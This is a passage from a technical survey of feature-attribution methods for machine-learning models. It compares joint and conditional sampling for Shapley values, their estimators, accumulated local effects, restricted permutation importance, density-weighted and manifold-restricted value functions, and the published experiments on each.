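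Some ambiguity would remain even if the whole path stayed on the manifold. In the example with $x_2 = x_1$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely through possible data. Integrated gradients still attributes 6 to $x_1$ and −5 to $x_2$ when $c = 5$, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ measures the effect of changing $x_1$ alone, and even the smallest such change leaves the manifold. Hooker and Mentch state that methods based on derivatives at real data points do not suffer from extrapolation, which is too optimistic when features are this strongly correlated. The data determine only that the two attributions sum to 1, not how that total is divided between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

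## Drawing the other features conditionally on the one that was set

Conditional sampling keeps the network's inputs on the data manifold. However, it requires estimating the distribution of the other features given the known ones, and it can give credit to features that the network ignores.

The value function is the average output over draws from this conditional distribution:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\; p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; dx_{\bar S}$$

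Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional value function agrees with the value function of joint sampling for every network only if the features are independent. The conditional average is also the guess of the network's output with the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows only $x_S$. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, cite this property in support of the definition, and several estimators rely on it.

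When the known values come from a real input, each draw fills in the other features to make a row that could have come from the data. Two networks with the same outputs on the data manifold therefore get the same attributions, as the models of the two temperature sensors did. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the main advantage of conditional sampling. They tested the method on an outlier detector whose correct explanation they knew. In normal rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were noisy readings of the opposite value from the other 15. An explanation counted as correct only if those five features received the five largest attributions.

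With joint sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong when there was more. Joint sampling mixes features from rows with a hidden 0 and rows with a hidden 1, so it creates outliers of its own. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors, but this comparison is its best case because Frye and colleagues drew from the exact conditional distributions, which nobody knows for real data.

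### Looking for matching rows

The obvious way to estimate $v(S)$ is to average the network's output over the rows whose known features match the input's. This works for a few yes/no features but fails when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an input whose every value is unique in the data. Once one feature is known, the only matching row is the input. The first feature in any order then moves the average from the baseline to $f(x)$, and the remaining features add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same attribution whatever the network computes.

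Sundararajan and Najmi found this on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, body mass index and sex received identical attributions in a linear model that used only body mass index. Counting near matches helps, but it requires choosing a tolerance. Tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave noticeably different attributions for some features, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose between them.

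### The Gaussian formula

One way out is to assume that the features are jointly normal. The other features are then also normal given the known ones, and they depend on the known ones through a matrix of weights,

$$B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{SS}$ contains the covariances among the known features, and $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ contains the covariances between the unknown and the known features. The unknown features have conditional mean $\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S)$, where $\mu$ denotes the unconditional means, and conditional covariance $\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$. Aas and colleagues estimate all these quantities from the training data, draw samples from the resulting distribution, and average the network's outputs.

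For the three features with correlations 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, suppose $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.8$ are known. If only $x_1$ were known, the expected value of $x_3$ would be $0.5x_1$. With both known, each gets a weight of only 0.26, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry mostly the same information. The expected value of $x_3$ is 0.26 × 2 + 0.26 × 1.8, or about 1.0, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.74.

Linear models need only the mean, since their average output equals their output at the average input. Chen and colleagues used this in their 2020 paper to write the Shapley values as

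$$\phi_i = \beta\,T^{(\mu)}\mu + \beta\,T^{(x)}x,$$

where $\beta$ is the row of coefficients and the two matrices for feature $i$ depend only on the covariances. Computing the matrices for all $d$ features takes time proportional to $d^3\,2^d$, but it has to be done only once. After that, each explanation takes a few matrix multiplications.

For two standardised features with correlation $r$, the result is short enough to write out:

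$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2)$$

Chen and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1). Joint sampling gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9 and $x_1$ is independent of both, conditional sampling gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55. The attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ then differ by only 0.1, although their coefficients differ by 1.

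### Copulas and weighted neighbours

Incomes and account balances are far from normal, and the Gaussian formula may draw a negative income. Aas and colleagues therefore also use a Gaussian copula, which keeps the observed distribution of each feature and assumes a normal form only for the dependence:

1. Replace each value with its percentile, and the percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable.
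2. Apply the Gaussian formula to these normal values and draw the unknown ones.
3. Convert the draws back to percentiles and then to values on the original scale.

The third step returns only values within the observed range. But the method still fails if the dependence between features has a different form from the one it assumes, for example if one feature is high whenever another is either very high or very low.

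Their third method makes no assumption about the form of the distribution. It gives every training row a weight that depends on how close its known features are to those of the input. The distance to row $i$ is

$$D_S(x, x^{(i)}) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_S^{(i)})^T\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x_S^{(i)})}{|S|}},$$

which for a single known feature is the difference in standard deviations. The weight is $\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The unknown features come from the rows with the largest weights, and $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the outputs.

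The four rows used earlier for $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ show the effect of the bandwidth. With $x_1$ set to 2, the rows gave outputs of 4, 2, 2 and 4, and their original values of $x_1$ were 2, 1, −1 and −2. A bandwidth of 0.5 gives them weights of about 1, 0.45, 0.001 and 0, so the weighted average is 3.4. A very small bandwidth keeps only the first row and gives 4, while a very large one weights all the rows equally and gives 3, the joint-sampling result. A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer rows to average, which increases the variance. Aas and colleagues either chose the bandwidth with a corrected version of Akaike's information criterion, which took a lot of computation, or fixed it at 0.1.

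With many known features, no row is close to the input in all of them. They therefore recommend using weighted neighbours for up to three known features and the Gaussian formula or the copula for more. They compared the methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values accurately. The hardest case was a boosted-tree model with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features.

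| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Joint sampling (KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.377 |
| Weighted neighbours | 0.307 |
| Neighbours, then copula | 0.236 |
| Neighbours, then Gaussian formula | 0.199 |

The Gaussian formula did better than the copula even though the features were not normal. In a simulation with three normal features, joint sampling had the largest error once the correlations exceeded 0.05. These results measure how well each method estimates the conditional values, so they don't show that one should want those values. The experiment by Janzing and colleagues on linear models had the same limitation for the unconditional values.

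The choice of distribution can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 28 features of bank customers' transactions to predict mortgage defaults. For one customer, a certain group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to joint sampling. They consider the combined method's answer more trustworthy because of their simulations, but the true values for this customer are unknown. With a fixed bandwidth, the combined method took no longer than joint sampling.

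### Generative and surrogate models

Frye and colleagues use neural networks to estimate either the conditional distribution or the value function itself. To estimate the distribution, they start with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a row into a few hidden numbers and a decoder turns these back into a row. They add a second encoder that receives only the known features, with the unknown ones replaced by −1, and train it to predict the hidden numbers the first encoder would produce from the complete row. To estimate $v(S)$, they feed the known features to the second encoder, draw hidden numbers from the distribution it predicts, decode them into complete rows and average the network's outputs for those rows. The same autoencoder can be used for every set of known features and every model that uses the data.

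The surrogate method trains a second network $g$ to predict the output of $f$ from the known features alone, so it doesn't need to draw the others. For each row, training reveals a random set $S$ of features, drawn according to the Shapley weights, and hides the rest. The loss is $|f(x) - g(x_S)|^2$. The conditional average minimizes expected squared error, so a well-trained $g$ returns $v(S)$. The original network only has to run on real rows, but each new model needs a new surrogate.

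The same squared error serves as a test on real data, where the true conditional values are unknown:

| Dataset | Joint sampling | Generative | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can bring the error to zero, because part of the input is always missing. The drug data contain only ten yes/no features, so Frye and colleagues could use exact matches as a benchmark. Exact matches had an error of 0.0436, and the surrogate's error was almost as low. The surrogate was also more stable than the generative method when they repeated the training, and it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

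*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) raises two objections to the surrogate. First, learning the outputs for every subset of features is harder than training the original network. Second, the surrogate depends only on the outputs of $f$ at the data points, whereas the true conditional expectation can also depend on its outputs elsewhere. The second objection matters most for small datasets, because they omit many plausible inputs and the surrogate is trained without the network's outputs on them. The paper also reports that the loss can stay low after someone alters the training objective, so a low loss does not rule out manipulation.

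### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate regression for each set of known features is often more accurate than training one surrogate for all of them, but ten features require 1,022 regressions. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and predicts the outcome for new rows in a single pass. For each set $S$, Olsen and Christensen give TabPFN the columns in $S$ and the outputs of the model they want to explain. TabPFN's prediction for the input being explained is the estimate of $v(S)$.

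They tested it on five real datasets with Frye and colleagues' error measure. The table covers four of these datasets and gives the best TabPFN variant that used a separate prediction for each set.

| Dataset | Features | Joint sampling | Random forest for each set | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.259 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
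| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

Joint sampling did worst on the abalone dataset, where the average correlation between the continuous features is 0.89. TabPFN was 3% more accurate on this dataset than the best earlier method. It took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, but it ran on a GPU and the earlier method ran on a CPU.

Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as "only marginally worse" where it is not the best method. That is fair for the Adult data but not for Wine, where its improvement over joint sampling was only about a fifth of that of random forests. The models for these two datasets consist of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, while TabPFN favours smooth functions. Its results were better for smooth models, which suggests that it would suit many neural networks, but none of the five models was a neural network.

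The number of feature sets still doubles with each added feature. Explaining the predictions for 162 people in the Adult data took about three days when TabPFN averaged eight passes. A single pass took 11 hours and gave almost the same error. Replacing the separate predictions with one TabPFN surrogate for all the sets gave worse results. The worst variants marked whole columns as missing, a pattern that Olsen and Christensen think was rare in the artificial datasets used to train TabPFN.

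### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

All these methods return a number without saying how far off it might be. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a global importance, which describes a feature's role across the whole dataset. The underlying value function measures how badly one would guess the network's output from the known features:

$$V(S) = -E\bigl[(f(X) - v(S; X))^2\bigr]$$

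$V$ equals minus the variance of the output when no feature is known and 0 when all features are known. Its Shapley values therefore divide that variance among the features.

Gnasso splits the data into three parts. For each part, he fits a Gaussian copula to the other two and uses it to fill in the missing features in that part's rows. Noise in a single estimate of $v(S)$ would inflate the squared error, so he makes two independent estimates, $v_a$ and $v_b$, from separate draws and uses the product $(f - v_a)(f - v_b)$. The errors of the two estimates are unrelated, so they average out of the product. A feature's importance is the mean of one value per row, and the spread of these values gives its standard error.

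In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of cases. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and more data did not improve it. The intervals were too narrow because the standard error underestimated the variation between datasets. With a copula of the wrong form, coverage was 80% and 88% for the two dependent features. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly correlated features, which are the main reason to use conditional sampling.

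Another of Gnasso's simulations shows a different problem. The model was $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, and $x_2$ was not used in the model but had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Under joint sampling, the true importance of $x_2$ is 0. Under conditional sampling it is 1.28, and the importance of $x_1$ falls from 4 to 2.72. The method found $x_2$ to be significant in all 60 repetitions. The value 1.28 is correct for the quantity that conditional sampling defines, so this was not an estimation error.

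### Credit for a feature the network ignores

Janzing and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. The model is $f = x_1$, and both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. The second feature has no influence on the output. The value functions are:

| Known features | Joint sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
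| $x_2$ | 1/2 | $x_2$, which equals $x_1$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Under conditional sampling, someone who learns $x_2$ first also learns the output. The guess moves from 1/2 to $x_1$, a contribution of $x_1 - 1/2$. Someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing more from $x_2$. The average over the two orders is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + 0\bigr] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}.$$

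When $x_1 = 1$, conditional sampling gives 0.25 to both $x_1$, which determines the output, and $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. Joint sampling gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

This looks like a contradiction, because Shapley values are supposed to give zero to a player who contributes nothing. But that axiom is about the game $v$, as its statement in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) makes clear. A player gets zero if joining never changes $v$, and under conditional sampling $x_2$ does change it. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a Dummy axiom for the model instead. Feature $i$ is a dummy if

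$$f(x_i, x_{-i}) = f(x_i', x_{-i})$$

for any two values $x_i$ and $x_i'$ and all values $x_{-i}$ of the other features, and a dummy must receive an attribution of zero. Joint sampling satisfies this axiom and conditional sampling violates it. Janzing and colleagues reach the same verdict from their causal argument, since overwriting $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in their diabetes data. Their linear model had nonzero coefficients for only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), yet conditional sampling gave the other seven nonzero attributions. They warn that this could mislead an audit that checks for a feature a company must not use.

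Chen and colleagues used data from a national health survey of 25,535 people in the United States to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then used the Gaussian formula to compute conditional Shapley values for these four inputs and for body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Body mass index received credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the importance of those inputs fell.

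### Proxies and the information in the data

Defenders of conditional sampling reply that this credit can be useful. A model can depend on a sensitive feature through proxies, other features that carry much of the same information. Removing sex from a model's inputs doesn't help much if occupation and marital status predict it.

Using census data on about 49,000 people, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who earned more than \$50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in the output when the recorded sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The importance of sex fell to zero with joint sampling but stayed about the same with conditional sampling.

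Both methods describe the new network accurately. Joint sampling correctly shows that switching the recorded sex no longer has much effect. But the new predictions are nearly the same as the old ones, so if the old ones were unfair to women, the new ones almost certainly are too. Frye and colleagues describe the difference this way: conditional values measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, not its dependence on the feature as a variable in a formula.

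The symmetry axiom supports a similar reading of Janzing's example. According to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), symmetry requires equal credit for features that are equally informative about the prediction. Two features that always have the same value are equally informative, so we should expect each to receive 0.25.

Frye and colleagues add that, for a perfect model of the data, conditional Shapley values describe the outcome itself. If $f$ gives the true probability of $y$ for every complete input, averaging over the unknown features gives $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability given the known ones. They checked this on the drug data, where a random forest used people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy on average. These improvements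 agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. Conditional values could therefore help a researcher decide what to measure, even if a model does not use every informative feature.

If a network predicts income only from hours worked, and men and women work different hours on average, conditional sampling still gives sex some credit. It would do the same for a network that inferred sex from the other features and penalised women. An auditor can therefore use the attribution to detect an association, but needs further work to find its source. The census experiment does not reveal this limit of the proxy argument. Chen and colleagues concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find proxies. They argue, partly from experiments on loans and gene expression, that the right choice of distribution depends on the application.

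Gnasso says his importance scores measure how the model itself uses its features. This is hard to reconcile with his own example, where a feature the model doesn't use has an importance of 1.28. It would be more accurate to say the scores measure which features help to predict the model's output.

### Estimation error and the choice of features

For two standardised normal features and a model that uses only $x_1$, the formula for linear models gives the unused feature

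$$\phi_2 = \frac{r}{2}\,\beta_1x_2.$$

Any correlation is therefore enough to give an unused feature a nonzero attribution, even one that exists only in the sample. With 100 rows, the estimated correlation between two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.1. A feature that the model doesn't use, and that is unrelated to the features it does use, would then receive an attribution of around 0.05 when $\beta_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Joint sampling gives such a feature an attribution of exactly zero at any sample size.

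The attributions depend on which features are listed, even when there is no estimation error. In the survey data, adding body mass index to the explanation changed the attributions of the other four features, although the model had not changed. In Janzing's example, if the list contains $k$ identical copies of $x_1$, each receives $1/(2k)$ when $x_1 = 1$, so one feature alone gets 0.5 and five get 0.1 each. Someone could therefore make a sensitive feature look unimportant by adding several close substitutes to the list, whether or not the model uses them.

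In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two features, $x$ and $y$, take the value 5 only together, and rarely. If the model is $y^2$ and $y$ is the only feature on the list, the value $y = 5$ gets an attribution of 22.5. Adding $x$ to the list halves this to 11.25. Conditional Shapley values are linear in the model as long as the list and the distribution stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi count a related case as a failure of linearity, because the attributions of two one-feature models don't add up to those of their sum. But the list changes in that case, since each of the separate models has one feature and their sum has two.

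Anyone publishing conditional attributions should therefore state which features were on the list and how they estimated the distribution of those features. Grouping correlated features also helps. Aas and colleagues cluster the features by rank correlation and add up the attributions within each cluster. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. In the example with identical copies, the group's total is 0.5 regardless of the number of copies, but this total does not show which copies the network uses.

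## Methods that move a feature only as far as the data allow

Joint sampling runs the network on unrealistic inputs, while conditional sampling attributes importance to features that the network does not use. Several methods are designed to avoid both problems. Some move a feature a short distance at a time, or replace it only with values that fit the rest of the row. Others allow large moves but give less weight to the outputs for unrealistic inputs, or discard them.

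### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a replacement for partial dependence curves. The method works as follows for feature $i$:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For every row in a bin, run the network with feature $i$ at the bin's upper edge and again with it at the lower edge, leaving the other features as they are.
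3. Average the differences between the two outputs over the rows in the bin.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest bin to the one that contains $a$.

With bin edges $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and $n_k$ rows in bin $k$, the curve is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_i(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(a)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{r \in \text{bin } k} \Bigl[ f\bigl(z_k, x^{(r)}_{-i}\bigr) - f\bigl(z_{k-1}, x^{(r)}_{-i}\bigr) \Bigr],$$

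where $k(a)$ is the bin that contains $a$. One usually subtracts a constant afterwards so that the curve averages zero over the data. For a smooth network and very narrow bins, the sum becomes an integral of $E[\partial f/\partial x_i \mid x_i = z]$ over $z$. ALE therefore uses the same conditional distribution as conditional sampling, but it averages the network's slope instead of its output.

In the four rows used earlier, $(x_1, x_2)$ is (2, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), and the function is $f = x_1x_2$. With one bin from −2 to 0 and another from 0 to 2, $x_2$ is always −1 in the lower bin, so moving $x_1$ from −2 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0. In the upper bin $x_2$ is always 1, so moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 2. The ALE curve is V-shaped, while the partial dependence curve is flat, because ALE uses each row's slope only in the bin that contains that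 row.

The comparison below of ALE, partial dependence and the conditional average uses two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. The ALE sum starts at $x_1 = 0$, and the values are not centred.

| | ALE | Partial dependence | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in $x_1$ for $f = x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Value at $x_1 = 2$ for $f = x_1x_2$ | 1.8 | 0 | 3.6 |

For the sum, each difference compares a row with itself, so $x_2$ cancels and only the effect of $x_1$ remains. The same cancellation gives an ignored feature an ALE of exactly zero. For the product, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $0.9z$ among rows with $x_1 = z$. Adding this up from 0 to 2 gives 0.9 × 2²/2 = 1.8. (Apley's paper prints a formula for the centred curve that is twice what its own definition implies.)

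Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1.8), which the data follow, the output rises by 3.6, half because $x_1$ changes and half because $x_2$ does. ALE assigns $x_1$ its half, which is the 1.8. But ALE adds up small effects from different rows, so it does not estimate the interventional expectation, which is the average output after someone sets $x_1$ to 2 in every row. The two differ whenever the feature interacts with others that are correlated with it.

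Friedman showed that if a function is a product of $g(x_1)$ and a function of the other features, partial dependence recovers $g(x_1)$ up to a constant factor. ALE guarantees this only if the factors depend on independent sets of features. Apley doubts that the property is desirable when the sets are dependent, and he calls the debate over $x_1x_2$ largely academic because nobody should interpret a single-feature curve alone when there is a strong interaction. ALE has a version for pairs of features, which compares the outputs at the four corners of small rectangles.

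Apley tested the method on neural networks with ten hidden units. The two features were almost equal, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. He trained 50 networks, each on 200 newly generated rows. The networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the theoretical limit of 97.2%. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time. For many networks, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use, and a user could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy.

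ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. It takes two per row regardless of the number of bins, while partial dependence takes one per row for each value on the curve, which is 25 times as many for a curve with 50 values.

ALE does not require an explicit model of the conditional distribution, but it does require a choice of bins. With wide bins, rows are moved off the manifold, while narrow bins contain too few rows for a stable average. If the bins hold equal numbers of rows, those at the ends of the range can be much wider than those in the middle. With 1,000 rows of a standard normal feature and 20 bins, a middle bin is about 0.13 wide, but the top one runs from 1.64 to the largest value, typically about 3.2. At a correlation of 0.9, moving a row from the bottom of that bin to the top leaves $x_2$ about three conditional standard deviations below its expected value. The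 ends of an ALE curve are therefore less reliable than the middle.

### Shuffling a feature within limits

A similar remedy for permutation importance is to replace a row's value of feature $j$ with one drawn to fit the rest of the row, rather than with any value from the data. This reverses conditional sampling, which draws the other features given the known ones. A feature the model ignores then gets an importance of exactly zero, because changing its value does not change the output. Hooker and Mentch recommend such conditional permutation as one alternative to ordinary shuffling.

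Residual permutation is a simple way to limit how far a feature moves. It predicts $x_j$ from the other features with a regression, shuffles the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) across the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, a row with $x_2 = 1.8$ has a predicted $x_1$ of 1.62. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the new $x_1$ will usually lie between about 0.75 and 2.5.

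The procedure assumes that a residual from one row would be equally plausible in any other. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this assumption can fail even for two uniform features between 0 and 1, because some of the new values fall outside that range. They therefore convert every feature to a normal scale first, as Aas and colleagues do for their Gaussian copula. They predict feature $j$ and shuffle its residuals on that scale, then convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the observed range.

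Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered rows follow the same distribution as the original rows if the features have a Gaussian copula. This assumption rules out, for example, two features that are closely related when both are low but only loosely related when both are high. For such features, shuffling would move large residuals from rows with high values to rows with low values and create unrealistic rows.

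Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, in 2015 to limit false discoveries in feature selection. Swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, so the altered row is as realistic as the original. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs on the normal scale too. They state that the resulting importance equals the one from residual permutation, but this can't hold for all knockoffs, because an exact copy of the data satisfies the definition and would give every feature an importance of zero. The importance therefore depends on both the network and how far the chosen construction moves the values.

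Christoph Molnar and colleagues proposed conditional subgroups, which do not require generating new values. A decision tree that predicts feature $j$ from the others divides the rows into subgroups, and the method shuffles feature $j$ only within each subgroup. It works only as far as the subgroups remove the dependence between feature $j$ and the others. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, dividing the rows into quarters by $x_2$ lowers the correlation to 0.37 in the two middle groups, but only to 0.71 in the two outer ones. More subgroups would lower it further but leave fewer rows in each to shuffle.

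### A different target for the ten-feature test

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test of Hooker and colleagues, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated and all coefficients are known. They first worked out what restricted importance should be for the true function. For a linear function and squared error, it is

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j}),$$

which is the formula for ordinary permutation importance per row, with the variance of the feature replaced by its variance given the other features. At $\rho = 0.9$, the correct importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ drops from 0.167 to 0.033. That puts them below $x_7$, at about 0.042, although their coefficients are twice as large.

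Hooker and colleagues wanted $x_1$ and $x_2$ to tie with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, because all five have the same coefficient. Under restricted permutation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should instead rank above only the irrelevant $x_6$, because each adds little information beyond what the other provides. No method can produce both rankings, so the choice of method depends on whether the user wants to know about the coefficients or about the information that only one feature carries.

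Borgonovo and colleagues trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows and averaged over 50 repetitions. The linear models and networks almost matched the new target with residual permutation on the normal scale. Knockoffs also came close, and forests varied more under both methods. The importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ under unrestricted shuffling stayed near its value for independent features in the linear models and networks, but rose in the forests. Hooker and colleagues had found inflated ranks for networks too, so the size of that error may depend on how one trains the network.

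The paper also turns ALE into two importance scores. The first is half the average squared difference across a bin, which shrinks as the bins get narrower. For a coefficient of 1 and a feature uniform between 0 and 1, it is 0.005 with ten bins and 0.00125 with twenty. The second divides each difference by the bin width before squaring it, which largely removes the dependence on bin width. The second score ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which is the ranking Hooker and colleagues wanted but not the one Borgonovo and colleagues were aiming for.

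On the Boston housing data, the differences were much larger. A linear regression with pairwise interactions explained 92% of the variance in the test prices. Yet shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, compared with a price variance of 84. The increase was 0.72 with residual permutation and 54 with knockoffs. For an area with a predicted price of \$6,000, SHAP attributed \$448,000 to the property tax rate. The calculation used altered inputs for which the model predicted prices as low as minus \$1 million.

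Predictions like these clearly show extrapolation, but a drop in importance may have another cause. For a neural network on the same data, highway access was about four times as important under unrestricted shuffling as under residual permutation. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the higher number as inflated. But in the ten-feature test, the importance of $x_1$ falls by a factor of five even for the true function, which makes no extrapolation errors. The paper also compares the predictions before and after shuffling, which is a better check.

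### Weighting outputs by density

Shapley values set several features at once, so small steps in one feature are not enough. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* instead multiplies every output by the probability density $p$ of its input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed baseline input, such as the mean, and a second version averages over many baselines. If an input is unrealistic, its density is close to zero, so the network's output there has little effect on $v$. The paper proves that no other value function satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom limits how much $v$ can change when someone alters the network where data are rare. Another requires $v$ to be linear in the density as well as in the network. This second axiom already favours multiplying the network's output by the density, and it is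 hard to see why an explanation should need it.

This method explains the product of the network's output and the data density, not the network alone. Its attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of $f(x) - f(x')$, so a network that returns 1 for every input gets nonzero attributions whenever the density differs between $x$ and $x'$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives a clearer example, in which $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$ and the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normals. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product and all the credit goes to $x_2$, which the network does not use.

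The method has to estimate the joint density only for real inputs and for mixtures of an input and the baseline. A classifier learns to distinguish real inputs from artificial mixtures. If it gives an input a probability $c$ of being real, the estimated density is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. On images from 50 classes, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that estimates conditional values. The paper's experiment on census data kept $c$ between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so the weights could differ by a factor of at most about 10,000. Densities can differ far more than that in data with many features, so the weights would reflect them only coarsely.

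In that experiment, a network predicted income with a deliberate bias related to sex. Further training reversed the effect of sex off the data manifold but left more than 99% of the test predictions unchanged. The measured importance of sex fell sharply with a fixed baseline and with joint sampling, by more than half with two conditional methods, and only slightly with density weighting. The comparison is slightly unfair to the conditional surrogate, because for that method the experiment altered the surrogate instead of the network.

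### Discarding inputs outside a region

Taufiq and colleagues use density only to decide which inputs to keep. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is joint sampling restricted to a region $Z$ that contains most of the data:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr]$$

To compute it, one draws the other features jointly from the data, discards any combination outside $Z$ and averages the remaining outputs. The general definition also allows for features that cause one another. $Z$ can be the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that $Z$ contains, say, 99.9% of the data. A variational autoencoder, a kernel density estimate or a classifier can be used to estimate the boundary.

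Changing the network outside $Z$ does not affect these attributions. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no distribution with this kind of robustness is closer to the interventional one than theirs. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output within $Z$.

However, the method can give credit to features that the network ignores. It guarantees these features zero credit only if $Z$ is a box, meaning that each feature's permitted range does not depend on the others. Correlated data fill a sloping band instead, so the guarantee does not apply. Taufiq and colleagues defend the resulting credit by noting that a second network, equal to $f$ inside $Z$ and 0 outside it, does depend on the ignored feature and has the same outputs as $f$ in $Z$. But an auditor who can run the network on any input can distinguish the two.

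Taufiq and colleagues first measured both sides of this trade-off with $x_1$ as the outcome and a second feature, $x_2$, that had a correlation of 0.85 with it. For the true function, joint sampling always ranked $x_1$ first. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked $x_2$ first for 4% of the inputs, density weighting for about 20% and conditional sampling for more than 30%. They then added $5x_2$ to the output outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Joint sampling now ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap for about 10%. In theory, the ManifoldShap figure should not have changed, so the method may have kept some of the altered inputs.

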